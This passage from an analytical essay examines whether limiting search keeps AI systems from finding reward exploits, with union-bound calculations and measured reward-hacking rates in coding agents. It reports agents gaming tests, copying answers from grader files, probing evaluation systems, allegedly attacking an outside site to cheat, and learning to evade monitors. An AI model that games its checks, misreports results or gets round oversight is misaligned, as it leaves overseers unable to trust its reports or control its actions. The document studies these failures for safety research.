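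A third reader asked whether a maximizer's access to more good options might make up for having to defend its evaluation. Turner said that an agent with good values could search over as many sensible plans as a maximizer does, and would use its understanding of itself to avoid the dangerous regions. Here he stops defending condition 5, because if the agent can search as widely as a maximizer, all the safety has to come from condition 4. The reader replied that they could not tell what mechanism would let an agent start with a few acceptable plans and safely widen its range, or why this would be easier than starting with all plans and ruling out the harmful ones.

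Turner's own sketch of such an agent also shows how a search can select strongly while drawing few samples at a time. In the sketch, which Turner says leaves a lot out, the agent begins with a plan to do nothing, asks a generative model for five modifications, accepts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. The n-fold cap multiplies at every step, so ten steps can make a particular sequence of changes up to 5<sup>10</sup>, or about ten million, times as likely. Each later round also starts from a plan that earlier scores have shaped, so the draws are not independent.

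### Diamonds and liemonds

In a separate online exchange, someone asked why an AI system's safety properties should have to withstand adversarial pressure. The questioner reasoned that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake. Two commenters, a critic and a defender of the objection, then argued at length.

The critic answered that the pressure comes from the agent's own planner. In a typical design, one network suggests actions, another predicts their results and a third estimates the value of those results. The agent searches through many predicted futures and acts on the one with the highest estimate. If the estimate for some strange outcome is far too high, the search effectively looks for that outcome. The critic exempted language models that only predict text, because they have no such planner.

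The defender replied that an agent decides what to ask its planner for. It asks for a route to a bar or a way to earn a promotion, and it has no particular reason to ask for whatever would maximize its value estimate.

They tested this on "liemonds", imaginary objects that the agent's value function mistakes for diamonds. Liemonds are so easy to make in bulk that they can earn many times the highest score available from real diamonds. The critic expected a capable agent to discover them. The defender pointed out that making liemonds takes different steps from making diamonds, and that training has rewarded only the steps that lead to diamonds. An agent that studies geology or visits jewellers will come across diamonds, and each success will make it better at finding more. The share of liemonds among its proposals therefore depends on what it has learned to look for. The defender added that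 a better plan generator needs fewer samples, and that its proposals will resemble past successes, where the agent's evaluations are fairly accurate.

This argument supports condition 4 by giving a mechanism for it. The critic mainly answered that capable agents generalize. A person who values saving lives may think of freezing people's heads so that their minds can be uploaded later, even though nothing in that person's experience ever rewarded the idea. A plan to print counterfeit money is similar to a plan to open a printing shop, so an agent that can think of one can probably think of the other. Restricting the agent's thoughts might reduce the number of routes to liemonds from a thousand to five, but a good optimizer is built to find rare solutions.

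The critic also doubted that training would remove the habit of trying strange tricks. Suppose the agent finds a flaw in its value function every hundred training steps, and human feedback takes fifty steps to correct each one. The flawed estimate rewards the trick until it is corrected. The reward then stops, but nothing has punished the habit that led to the trick. The defender expected the habit to fade anyway, because the habits that produce diamonds keep earning rewards and gradually take over the agent's decisions. Neither had measurements, and the answer presumably depends on how often a given training run rewards a successful trick, which people can measure in real systems.

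Liemonds and the blackboard runes are both worthless outputs with enormous scores, so in these examples the largest errors fall on the worst outputs, which violates condition 2. Turner and the defender of the objection accept that choosing the highest score would go badly wrong if the search reached such an output. They defend the reach claim and have in effect given up the selection claim for wide searches.

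### Ten thousand candidates and 14 bits

The same exchange produced the best-known figure in this debate. The defender asked readers to imagine an image generator and a separate program that scores how much each image looks like a face. Some patterns that look nothing like a face could get absurdly high scores. But a generator trained on photographs turns almost any random input into a natural-looking image. The defender bet that if someone generated 10,000 images and kept the five highest-scoring ones, all five would still be faces.

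The critic responded by separating two ways to use a generator for planning. If engineers train the generator to produce high-scoring futures, the critic expected it to produce exploits unless the scorer is very robust. If they leave the generator alone, draw 10,000 futures and pick the one with the highest score, they apply only about 14 bits of optimization. More generally, the critic argued that if it takes b bits of selection to make the generator produce an exploit, engineers can safely apply slightly fewer than b bits. The critic added that b might be large enough for the scheme to work fine in practice.

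The person who offered the 14-bit argument thought that robustness was necessary, and made the argument as a concession about one design. The argument also excludes training on the score.

The figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws, which for 10,000 is 13.3. An exploit that takes b bits to reach is one that turns up with probability q = 2<sup>−b</sup> per draw. With s bits of selection, the number of draws is n = 2<sup>s</sup>, and the union bound becomes

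$$nq = 2^{\,s-b}.$$

The argument is therefore the union bound written in logarithms, and it has the same gap. It supplies s but no information about b, so 14 bits could be very safe or not safe at all.

"Slightly fewer" also understates the margin needed. One bit below the threshold, a search's candidates include half an exploit on average, and the chance of drawing at least one is 39%. The search must stay 6.6 bits below the threshold to reduce that chance to 1%.

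The critic noted that engineers could get more out of the procedure by repeating it, but repetition also uses up the safety margin. A million separate tasks use up 19.9 bits of it, and chained rounds can use it up much faster. A system that picks the best of 10,000 options for each of three parts of a plan scores only 30,000 options but can apply up to 39.9 bits of selection to the whole plan.

### Generators, people and chatbots

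Some writers call human values fragile because leaving out one component could ruin everything. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who has written a list of objections to the standard case for AI risk, made a related argument in reply. She noted that a face without a nose also stops looking like a typical face, yet machine-learning systems that imitate faces do not tend to make that kind of error. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the proper test is the image that a model would rate as most face-like.

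Grace has in mind sampling from a learned distribution, while Soares has in mind maximizing a learned score. Another participant pointed out that the best image generators do sample, and that people rarely push them to an extreme unless they want something horrifying. The same person reported that when planning systems built on these generators give more weight to the score, their plans score higher but look less and less realistic. If so, an engineer can weaken condition 4 by increasing that weight, without drawing more samples. Grace's argument supports the safety of generators at ordinary settings, and it supports the safety of agents only to the extent that they choose plans in the same way.

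In the exchange about adversarial robustness, another commenter argued that the example of people proves perfect robustness is unnecessary. Human values have plenty of weak points, but people manage because they don't search for extreme errors in their own judgment. The commenter also cited ChatGPT. Users can make it misbehave, but it doesn't seek out situations where it fails, so users who aren't trying to break it are mostly unaffected.

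That is a fair description of the average user, but as the union bound showed, a low average rate gives no protection on the worst prompts. The commenter also observed that AI systems at the time could rarely influence their own future inputs. An agent that decides which files to open and writes notes for itself can. The comparison with people has a similar limit. The commenter gave the example of a 30,000-word book that a genie has written to convince its reader that the book contains the solution to AI alignment. Few people would trust it. Human judgment works tolerably well on the inputs people normally meet, but it might fail badly on inputs chosen by a stronger optimizer.

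A commenter under *useful does not mean secure* argues that designers should aim to keep search limited. Security against powerful adversarial optimization is difficult, so it seems better to avoid needing it by not building systems that apply such optimization. The commenter allows an exception for a single step that makes a system vastly superintelligent. The advice to satisfy condition 5 is sensible, but the commenter gives no evidence that current systems do.

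### The authors and the five conditions

None of these writers defends the assumption that errors have light tails or the assumption that error is independent of true value. Turner and the defender in the liemond exchange assume that errors are small on the plans an agent ordinarily considers, which is weaker than a claim about tails. Nobody argues that draws are independent either, although the 14-bit calculation assumes this within each round. Most of their arguments concern condition 4 and rely on thought experiments and analogies.

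In the table, "argued for" means that the author gives a reason, whether or not the reason is a good one.

| Author or argument | 1. Light-tailed error | 2. Error independent of value | 3. Independent draws | 4. Proposals far from exploits | 5. Few effective candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Not addressed; assumes small errors on ordinary plans | Not addressed; his example violates it | Not addressed; his sketch violates it | Argued for, from the agent's motives | Argued for, without a number |
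| Defender in the liemond exchange | Not addressed; assumes accurate scores on familiar plans | Not addressed; the example violates it | Not addressed | Argued for, from what training rewards | Argued for briefly |
| 14-bit argument | Not addressed | Not addressed | Assumed within each round | Assumed | Stated as 10,000 draws |
| Grace | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Argued for, by analogy with faces | Not addressed |
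| Commenter on people and ChatGPT | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Argued for, from examples | Not addressed |
| Commenter under *useful does not mean secure* | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Proposed as a design goal |

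## Checking how often the system already proposes exploits

Condition 4 depends on the exploit rate q, the chance that a single output is an exploit before any selection. The defenders of limited search argue that q is small, but they don't measure it. Measuring it mostly means sampling outputs and counting the exploits. The hard parts are deciding what counts as an exploit and ruling out rates too low to detect with a sample of practical size.

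### Defining and labelling exploits

Testers should define what counts as an exploit before looking at any outputs. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents on repair tasks, uses three levels. An attempt is undesirable behaviour, such as probing for solution files, that mostly doesn't affect the result. An exploit is a strategy meant to pass the checks without making the intended repair, such as a temporary recovery in place of a lasting fix. A successful exploit also earns the award. Only successful exploits matter for the union bound, because a failed exploit doesn't get a high proxy score, so selection will normally discard it. Failed exploits are still a warning, since a scorer with a different flaw might accept them.

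Impossible tasks remove most of the judgment from identifying exploits. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different outputs for the same input. An agent that follows the specification must fail, so every pass is an exploit. Because the agent cannot pass honestly, the pass rate measures how often it cheats when stuck, which will usually be more often than it cheats on tasks it can do.

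On ordinary tasks, exploits have to be found before they can be counted, and every method misses some. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two methods on the same runs of a Claude model. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, inspected runs with suspiciously high scores and also had another model flag suspected cheating. Together the two methods found five cheats, only two of which both methods caught. If a labeller catches a fraction r of exploits, the measured rate is r times the true rate. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, model-based monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software repairs. At 42%, the true rate is more than twice the measured one.

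Some behaviour is hard to classify under any definition. On one METR task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to programming-contest questions, wrongly assuming the answers were on the machine. METR counted this as cheating. Such code can't raise the score, so it isn't an exploit in the sense used here, but it shows what the model tends to propose.

The sample should come from the prompts and settings that the real system will use. Repeated runs of one task provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a suite of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When behaviour varies this much between tasks, a thousand runs on ten tasks are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand.

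### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose that m independent outputs contain no exploits. If the true rate is q, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually write it as 3/n, but here n is already the search budget.

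In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), for example, a small language model worked on impossible coding tasks 36 times and never hid a failure from the user. The rule gives an upper bound of 8.3% on the rate of hidden failures, and the exact formula gives 8.0%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that hides a failure in about one run in twelve.

The rule and the union bound together determine how much testing the reach claim needs. After m clean outputs, the chance that a search with n draws includes an exploit is at most about 3n/m. Keeping that bound below 1% takes 300 clean outputs per draw, or 4,800 for best-of-16. Keeping it below 1% across a million such tasks combined would take 4.8 billion. If the sample contains one exploit, the upper bound on the exploit rate per draw rises from about 3/m to about 4.7/m.

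These intervals account for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used fixed rules to flag exploits, then read 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits. By the rule of three, exploits could still make up as much as 6% of unflagged runs. That is higher than the exploit rate Thaman reports for eight of the 13 models tested.

### Rare errors and common errors

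The amount of search needed to do harm depends on how common the misjudged outputs are. In Wahi's example with five outputs, scorer A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while scorer B overrates the worthless output a, which makes up half of what the system produces. Best-of-n gives these average true values:

| Draws n | Scorer A (rare errors) | Scorer B (common error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
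| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.63 | less than 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.35 | less than 0.001 |

Under scorer B, harm begins with the second draw, and eight draws destroy nearly all the value. The average proxy score still rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was improving.

Common errors are at least easy to find. Someone who read ten unselected outputs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing output a, but would miss both d and e about two-thirds of the time. A small sample can therefore rule out the errors that make a small search dangerous, as long as the reader judges the outputs' true value and not just their scores.

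Wahi also models training and prompt revision on the same outputs. In the training model, each output's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under scorer A, true value peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The prompt model can shift the probabilities only in one direction and by a limited amount. Under scorer A, its true value ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate probability on the exploit. Under scorer B, the same limits don't prevent true value from dropping to 0.04.

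These are calculations, not experiments on language models, but Wahi also describes a case from a working system. One prompt revision raised a judge model's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Larger budgets in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed N short action sequences and a checker predicted the result of each. The robot then carried out the first five steps of the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers tried N = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75 on 60 tasks, with ten episodes per setting.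 An episode could last 200 steps, or 40 decisions, so at N = 75 the checker could score up to 3,000 candidates.

The researchers deliberately gave the checker one of three faults. It misplaced objects by random distances with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis, or it simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Tasks and checker | Change in N | Completed safely | Broke a safety constraint |
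|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, accurate checker | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% |
| All 60, faulty checkers pooled | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Human-safety group, arm too strong | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Obstacle group, arm too strong | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% |
| Handing over a soda, misplaced objects | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |

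With larger budgets, the system tended to choose actions whose scores were too high. In a task with a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward under an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the checker predicted to be unsafe. Even so, the number of unsafe decisions rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. This filter can't remove them because the checker predicted that they were safe.

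The last four rows of the table need some caution because the researchers chose them for showing the effect strongly. The soda result fell from five successes in ten episodes to one in ten, which could be chance. Over all 60 tasks, even the faulty checkers made the robot slightly safer and more successful than no selection, though they improved safe completion only about half as much as an accurate checker did.

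The robot also broke a safety constraint in one episode in ten without selection, so unsafe actions were already easy to find. The study is better evidence about the selection claim, which held weakly on average and failed on some tasks.

### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026 models

Most measurements of q come from coding agents, where researchers call exploits reward hacking or cheating. In the table, "released" means available to customers or as downloadable weights. Each trial is a whole run, in which the agent may try the tests several times.

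| Source | Model and stage | Tasks | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, early version before release | HCAST | 0.7% |
| METR | o3, early version before release | One RE-Bench task | 100% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, released | Impossible software repairs, one-off | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, released | Impossible short problems, one-off | 2.9% |
| Thaman | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, released | Standard tasks | 0% (upper bound 1.3%) |
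| Thaman | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, released | Harder variants | 1.8% and 1.2% |
| Thaman | o3, released | Standard tasks; harder variants | 11.8%; 19.6% |
| Thaman | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released | Standard tasks; harder variants | 13.9%; 22.3% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5, released | Impossible short problems, one-off | 43% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5, released | Impossible short problems, one-off | 5.6% |
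| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5, released | Impossible short problems, one-off | 3.3% |

None of these figures is for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Best-of-n in a product samples from the released model, so the released model's rate is the relevant one. For a training run, the relevant rate is that of the model the run starts from.

The chance of an exploit among sixteen draws stays below 1% only if q is at most about 0.06%. Every nonzero rate in the table is more than ten times that, and the upper bound on the zero rate is about twenty times that. At the rate for Opus 5.5, sixteen independent runs would include an exploit 60% of the time, or less often if the exploits cluster on a few tasks. Only exploits pass on an impossible task, so if the runs included one, a program that kept the run with the best test result would return an exploit. The reach claim therefore fails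 for test-gaming by coding agents at ordinary search budgets.

Other evaluations support the same conclusion but give no usable percentage. METR (2026) tested the final pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's tests of hacking skills, and treats its counts as lower bounds.

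In Anthropic's main experiment on reward hacking, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about reward hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. Once the model learned to exploit those environments, it also misbehaved in other ways. Rogero's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists deception and sabotage of safety research among them. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of exploits, the experiment shows what can follow when a model has that knowledge, but not how often a model would propose exploits without being taught about them. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released code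 and some model checkpoints, which outsiders could use to track the exploit rate through training.

The prompt can change the rate as much as the choice of model does. On short problems with conflicting tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain when it found a flawed test. Just forbidding cheating may do little. In METR's trials on one task, o3 cheated in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and after METR added "Please do not cheat." An estimate of q is therefore valid only for the prompts in the sample.

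Most of these exploits do little harm. METR described o3's cheating in 2025 as relatively benign and usually easy to notice. But AISI reports that one model, given a task that was accidentally unsolvable, ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. A defender of the objection can reasonably say that only events this serious should count as exploits. Their rate per draw is surely far lower than the rates in the table, but nobody has measured it.

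### Why exploits appear without much search

In Ghosh's experiments, 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests. In those cases, the agent read the tests, saw the contradictory one and wrote code to satisfy it. These cases fit Shah's point that how an agent generates plans matters more than how many it generates, because the first plan was already an exploit.

Reasoning can lead a model directly to an exploit. In one of Thaman's tasks, the model had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. An o3 agent listed the files in its folder, noticed an index meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps. Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. Shortcuts are also more attractive when the honest work is longer. Successful honest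 runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder variants. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder variants, even though the available exploits were the same.

Models also learn about exploits from documents, which is how Anthropic taught them hacks in its experiment. They can also get the idea from the task itself. METR found that cheating was over 43 times more common on RE-Bench than on HCAST. It suggested that this was partly because agents on RE-Bench could see all of the scoring code, though the tasks may also have been harder.

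Models also learn to cheat in earlier training. A model earns no reward from METR's tests, so METR interprets cheating there as something the model learned when cheating was rewarded. The attempts to read answers that didn't exist fit this explanation. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. The one trained mainly on example answers exploited 0.6% of tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning exploited 13.9%. The two differ in their whole later training, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

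Habits can pass from one model to the next. Rogero recounts how a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which then did the same. A developer who samples one answer from such a model does no search at that point, but earlier searches have already shaped the answer.

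### Evidence that rates are falling

Some evidence suggests that developers are succeeding in removing this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, and that OpenAI's models improved less. On *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for test-gaming, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

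Engineers can also lower q without changing the model. When Thaman restricted file access, checked intermediate steps and protected the scoring code, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also hurt honest performance. This is probably the most useful evidence for a defender of limited search, because it means developers partly control condition 4.

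It is less certain how far these improvements reach. *EvilGenie* could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results are consistent with that: the two Claude models with no exploits on standard tasks had some on the harder variants, though neither increase is statistically significant by itself. Rates can also vary widely within a single generation. In Ghosh's figures, Sonnet 5.5 cheated almost eight times as often as Opus 5.5. AISI found no clear trend with capability in either direction and thinks a developer's training methods matter more.

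The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Coding or Cheating?* cleared Opus 4.8, but Rogero cites an analysis of the same model by Cursor, a company that makes coding software. In that analysis, an auditing model judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful repairs on one benchmark had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A count that includes looking up the answer can therefore differ from one that includes only tampering with tests, and both can be correct.

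A falling rate may also mean that testers are catching fewer exploits. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. That would lower r, the fraction of exploits that testers catch, and make q look smaller than it is.

### Whether training leaves the base model's range

If training only makes existing outputs more or less likely, testers could in principle find every exploit by sampling before training begins. Researchers have debated whether training is limited in this way mostly for mathematics, where a program checks the model's answers and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. They often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the base model catches up with the trained model at large k, training has probably made the model more reliable without teaching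 it anything new.

Several recent results support that view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studies a small model on 120 competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single try from 10.00% to 19.32%. But when the researchers changed a small fraction of the base model's word choices, the base model did better than the trained model at 256 tries. The trained model's answers also varied much less, averaging 3.2 different openings in 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of final outputs but did not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

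Other researchers disagree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple steps the model can already perform, and so builds long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model is able to solve. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that training mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

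All of this work concerns correct answers. Applying it to exploits is an inference, but it seems a fair one, since training rewards a high score however the model obtained it. The first view is only partly reassuring, because a large training run can find and reinforce exploits that a test with 256 samples would miss. A sample of that size reliably includes only behaviour that occurs in more than about 1% of outputs, while the training run in *From Rebound to Remedy* scored 51,200 outputs, 200 times as many. Reweighting alone could also explain the gap between the two DeepSeek models.

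For rare exploits, the practical problem is nearly the same whether training creates the exploit or amplifies one already in the base model. Suppose that an exploit takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. The full exploit then appears in one of every 100,000 outputs. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it appears in 59% of outputs. A tester who read 10,000 outputs before training would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no exploit, and so would need to repeat the test on later checkpoints even after finding nothing in the starting model.

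## Counting the candidates and checking whether the draws are independent

Defenders of limited search usually cite the number of answers a system compares for one request. Condition 5 is about the effective number of candidates, which must also account for the scoring done in training.

For a single exploit, the effective number has an exact definition. Suppose that one draw from the starting model produces the exploit with probability q, and that the whole process, training included, comes upon it with probability p. The effective number is the number of independent draws that would give the same p:

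$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)} \approx \frac{p}{q} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

For n independent draws from the starting model, the effective number of candidates is n. For a search that learns from its scores, the number depends on the exploit. Two exploits that are equally rare at the start may have very different effective numbers, because the scores steer the search toward one and away from the other. A tester therefore has to estimate a trained model's effective number separately for each kind of exploit that matters.

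### Scored outputs in a training run

The raw number of candidates is easier to calculate. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) gives it for reinforcement learning on language models as the number of training steps times the prompts per step times the outputs, or rollouts, sampled for each prompt. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open language models, and *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) both publish these figures. The last column assumes that the exploit's rate stays at one in a million throughout the run.

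| Training run | Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per step | Steps | Total rollouts | Chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, search | 32 | 2,048 | 40 | 81,920 | 8% |
| *K2-Horizon*, tool use | 128 | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 | 19% |
| *Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 16 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 million | 98% |
| *Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, 360-million-parameter model | 128 | 32,768 | 1,500 | 49 million | over 99.99% |

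Even smaller training recipes draw many more samples than best-of-16. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes a run with only five rollouts per prompt, but it uses 53,000 prompts, so a single pass through the data produces 265,000 rollouts.

The *K2-Horizon* totals are minimums because its training code discards any group of rollouts that all received the same score and samples more to fill the batch. Rollouts may also be the wrong unit to count, since one tool call can be an exploit if it overwrites a file the grader reads. The tool-use model made 4.74 million tool calls, or about 23 per rollout. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a single rollout can involve nine cooperating agents. Its batch also grew during training from 200 groups of rollouts to as many as 900, so a count of candidates based on the settings at the first step would be too low.

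### Restarts, chosen runs and use after release

Developers usually do more than one training run. If they discard a failed run and keep nothing from it, its rollouts have no effect on the final model. But if they compare several finished runs and release the one with the highest proxy score, they are doing best-of-n on whole models, and the n-fold cap applies to runs as well as outputs. Suppose one run in a hundred learns an exploit, and the exploit gives it the top score. A developer who picks the best of ten runs will release such a model 9.6% of the time.

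Runs can differ this much by luck. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues trained small language models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The models had to learn this for nine pairs of tools and obstacles. Of 210 reinforcement-learning runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the pairs, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn all nine and the other none.

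Choosing when to stop a training run is also a form of selection, and each checkpoint compared counts as another candidate. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) describes training a model to classify software weaknesses, and reports that every configuration improved for several epochs and then got worse. The researchers had set aside no validation data, so they picked the best epoch by its score on the test benchmark, which they acknowledge is a problem. After that, the benchmark could no longer provide an independent estimate of the chosen checkpoint's quality.

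After release, every request adds draws. A product that answers a million requests a day with one draw each exceeds the 204,800 rollouts of the *K2-Horizon* tool-use run in about five hours. These draws count toward the chance that some user encounters an exploit, as in the union bound over many tasks, but they don't change the model unless the developer trains the next version on the answers that scored well. Users also run their own searches when they regenerate an answer until they like it.

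### Draws that repeat one another

Draws that resemble one another lower a search's effective number, but they also weaken the tests that are supposed to show that q is small. Suppose that a tester collects 10,000 outputs, 100 from each of 100 prompts, and finds no exploits. If the outputs were independent, the rule of three would put the exploit rate below 0.03%. Now suppose that only a share s of prompts can trigger the exploit, and that the model produces it at rate r on those prompts. The chance of a clean test is

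$$\left[\,1 - s + s(1-r)^{100}\,\right]^{100}.$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives the largest share of vulnerable prompts that the test does not rule out. Multiplying that share by r gives the largest average exploit rate.

| Exploit rate on vulnerable prompts (r) | Largest share of vulnerable prompts (s) | Largest average exploit rate (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
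| 1% | 4.7% | 0.047% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.031% |

In the top row, the 10,000 outputs count as only 100 independent draws, so the bound is a hundred times weaker than it looked. Clustering barely matters in the bottom row. METR's results for o3, which cheated in every run of one task, resemble the top row.

Clustering reduces the effective number of independent draws in both the search and the test, but these effects cancel only if the system's users repeat prompts as often as the tester did. If the system instead answers 1,000 new prompts once each, the average number of exploits could be as high as 0.3 under the naive bound and 30 under the bound in the top row. The tester could have avoided this problem without drawing more outputs by sampling one output from each of 10,000 prompts, chosen independently from those that users send. The limit of 0.03% would then hold for any value of r.

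Rollouts on different prompts can still share a cause. The *K2-Horizon* team put a GitHub credential into the sandboxes where its agents worked. The credential initially gave access to the team's private repositories by mistake, and agents could find solutions to their tasks there. A fault like this gives every rollout the same opportunity at once, and nobody could have predicted what the agents would do with it from clean outputs in a sandbox without the fault, however many there were.

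### Draws that follow the score

Repeated candidates make a search effectively smaller than its candidate count, but using earlier scores to choose the next candidates can make it effectively much larger. For example, if an exploit has eight parts and a fresh draft contains all eight with probability 10<sup>−8</sup>, independent sampling would need about 100 million drafts on average to find it. Suppose the system instead revises its best draft ten times per round and keeps the highest-scoring revision. If each revision has a 10% chance of adding the next part, and each part raises the score, a round adds a part 65% of the time. The search then finishes after about twelve rounds, or around 120 scored drafts.

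That example works only if each part raises the score. If only the complete exploit raises it, the scores can't guide the search, and keeping the best draft doesn't help. A defender of limited search can point to exploits of this kind, but partial credit is common in training. *K2-Horizon* used continuous scores for its tool-use and office-work tasks. Such scores help a model learn hard tasks step by step, and they would help it learn a multi-part exploit in the same way.

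Gradient-based searches can go even further. In one test, Kwa and colleagues adjusted the tokens of an answer over 1,000 iterations to raise its reward-model score. They put the log-probability of the best result, under the chat model they started from, at about −1,340 nats, or roughly one in 10<sup>582</sup>. Sampling would never produce that sequence in practice. Yet it scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average answer, so it was not a dramatic exploit. The number of search steps is therefore a poor guide to how far a search has gone.

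Counting every output that an adaptive search could visit would make the count too high. Zhang and colleagues point out that bounds covering all of a learning algorithm's options can be far too pessimistic, because the algorithm explores only the region its data lead it to. They instead measure how much information the algorithm takes from its data. For a trained model, the practical equivalent is to sample from successive checkpoints and see how the exploit rate changes.

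*K2-Horizon* made such a comparison for correct answers. Early in the training of its office-work model, a single attempt succeeded on 73.3% of tasks, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 90.7%. By the end, a single attempt succeeded on 89.3%. One late attempt was therefore nearly as likely to succeed as a set of 32 early ones, although the comparison is rough because the tasks at the two stages were different. The share of tasks that all 32 attempts failed also dropped, from 9.3% to 1.9%, so training had extended what the model could solve in 32 attempts.

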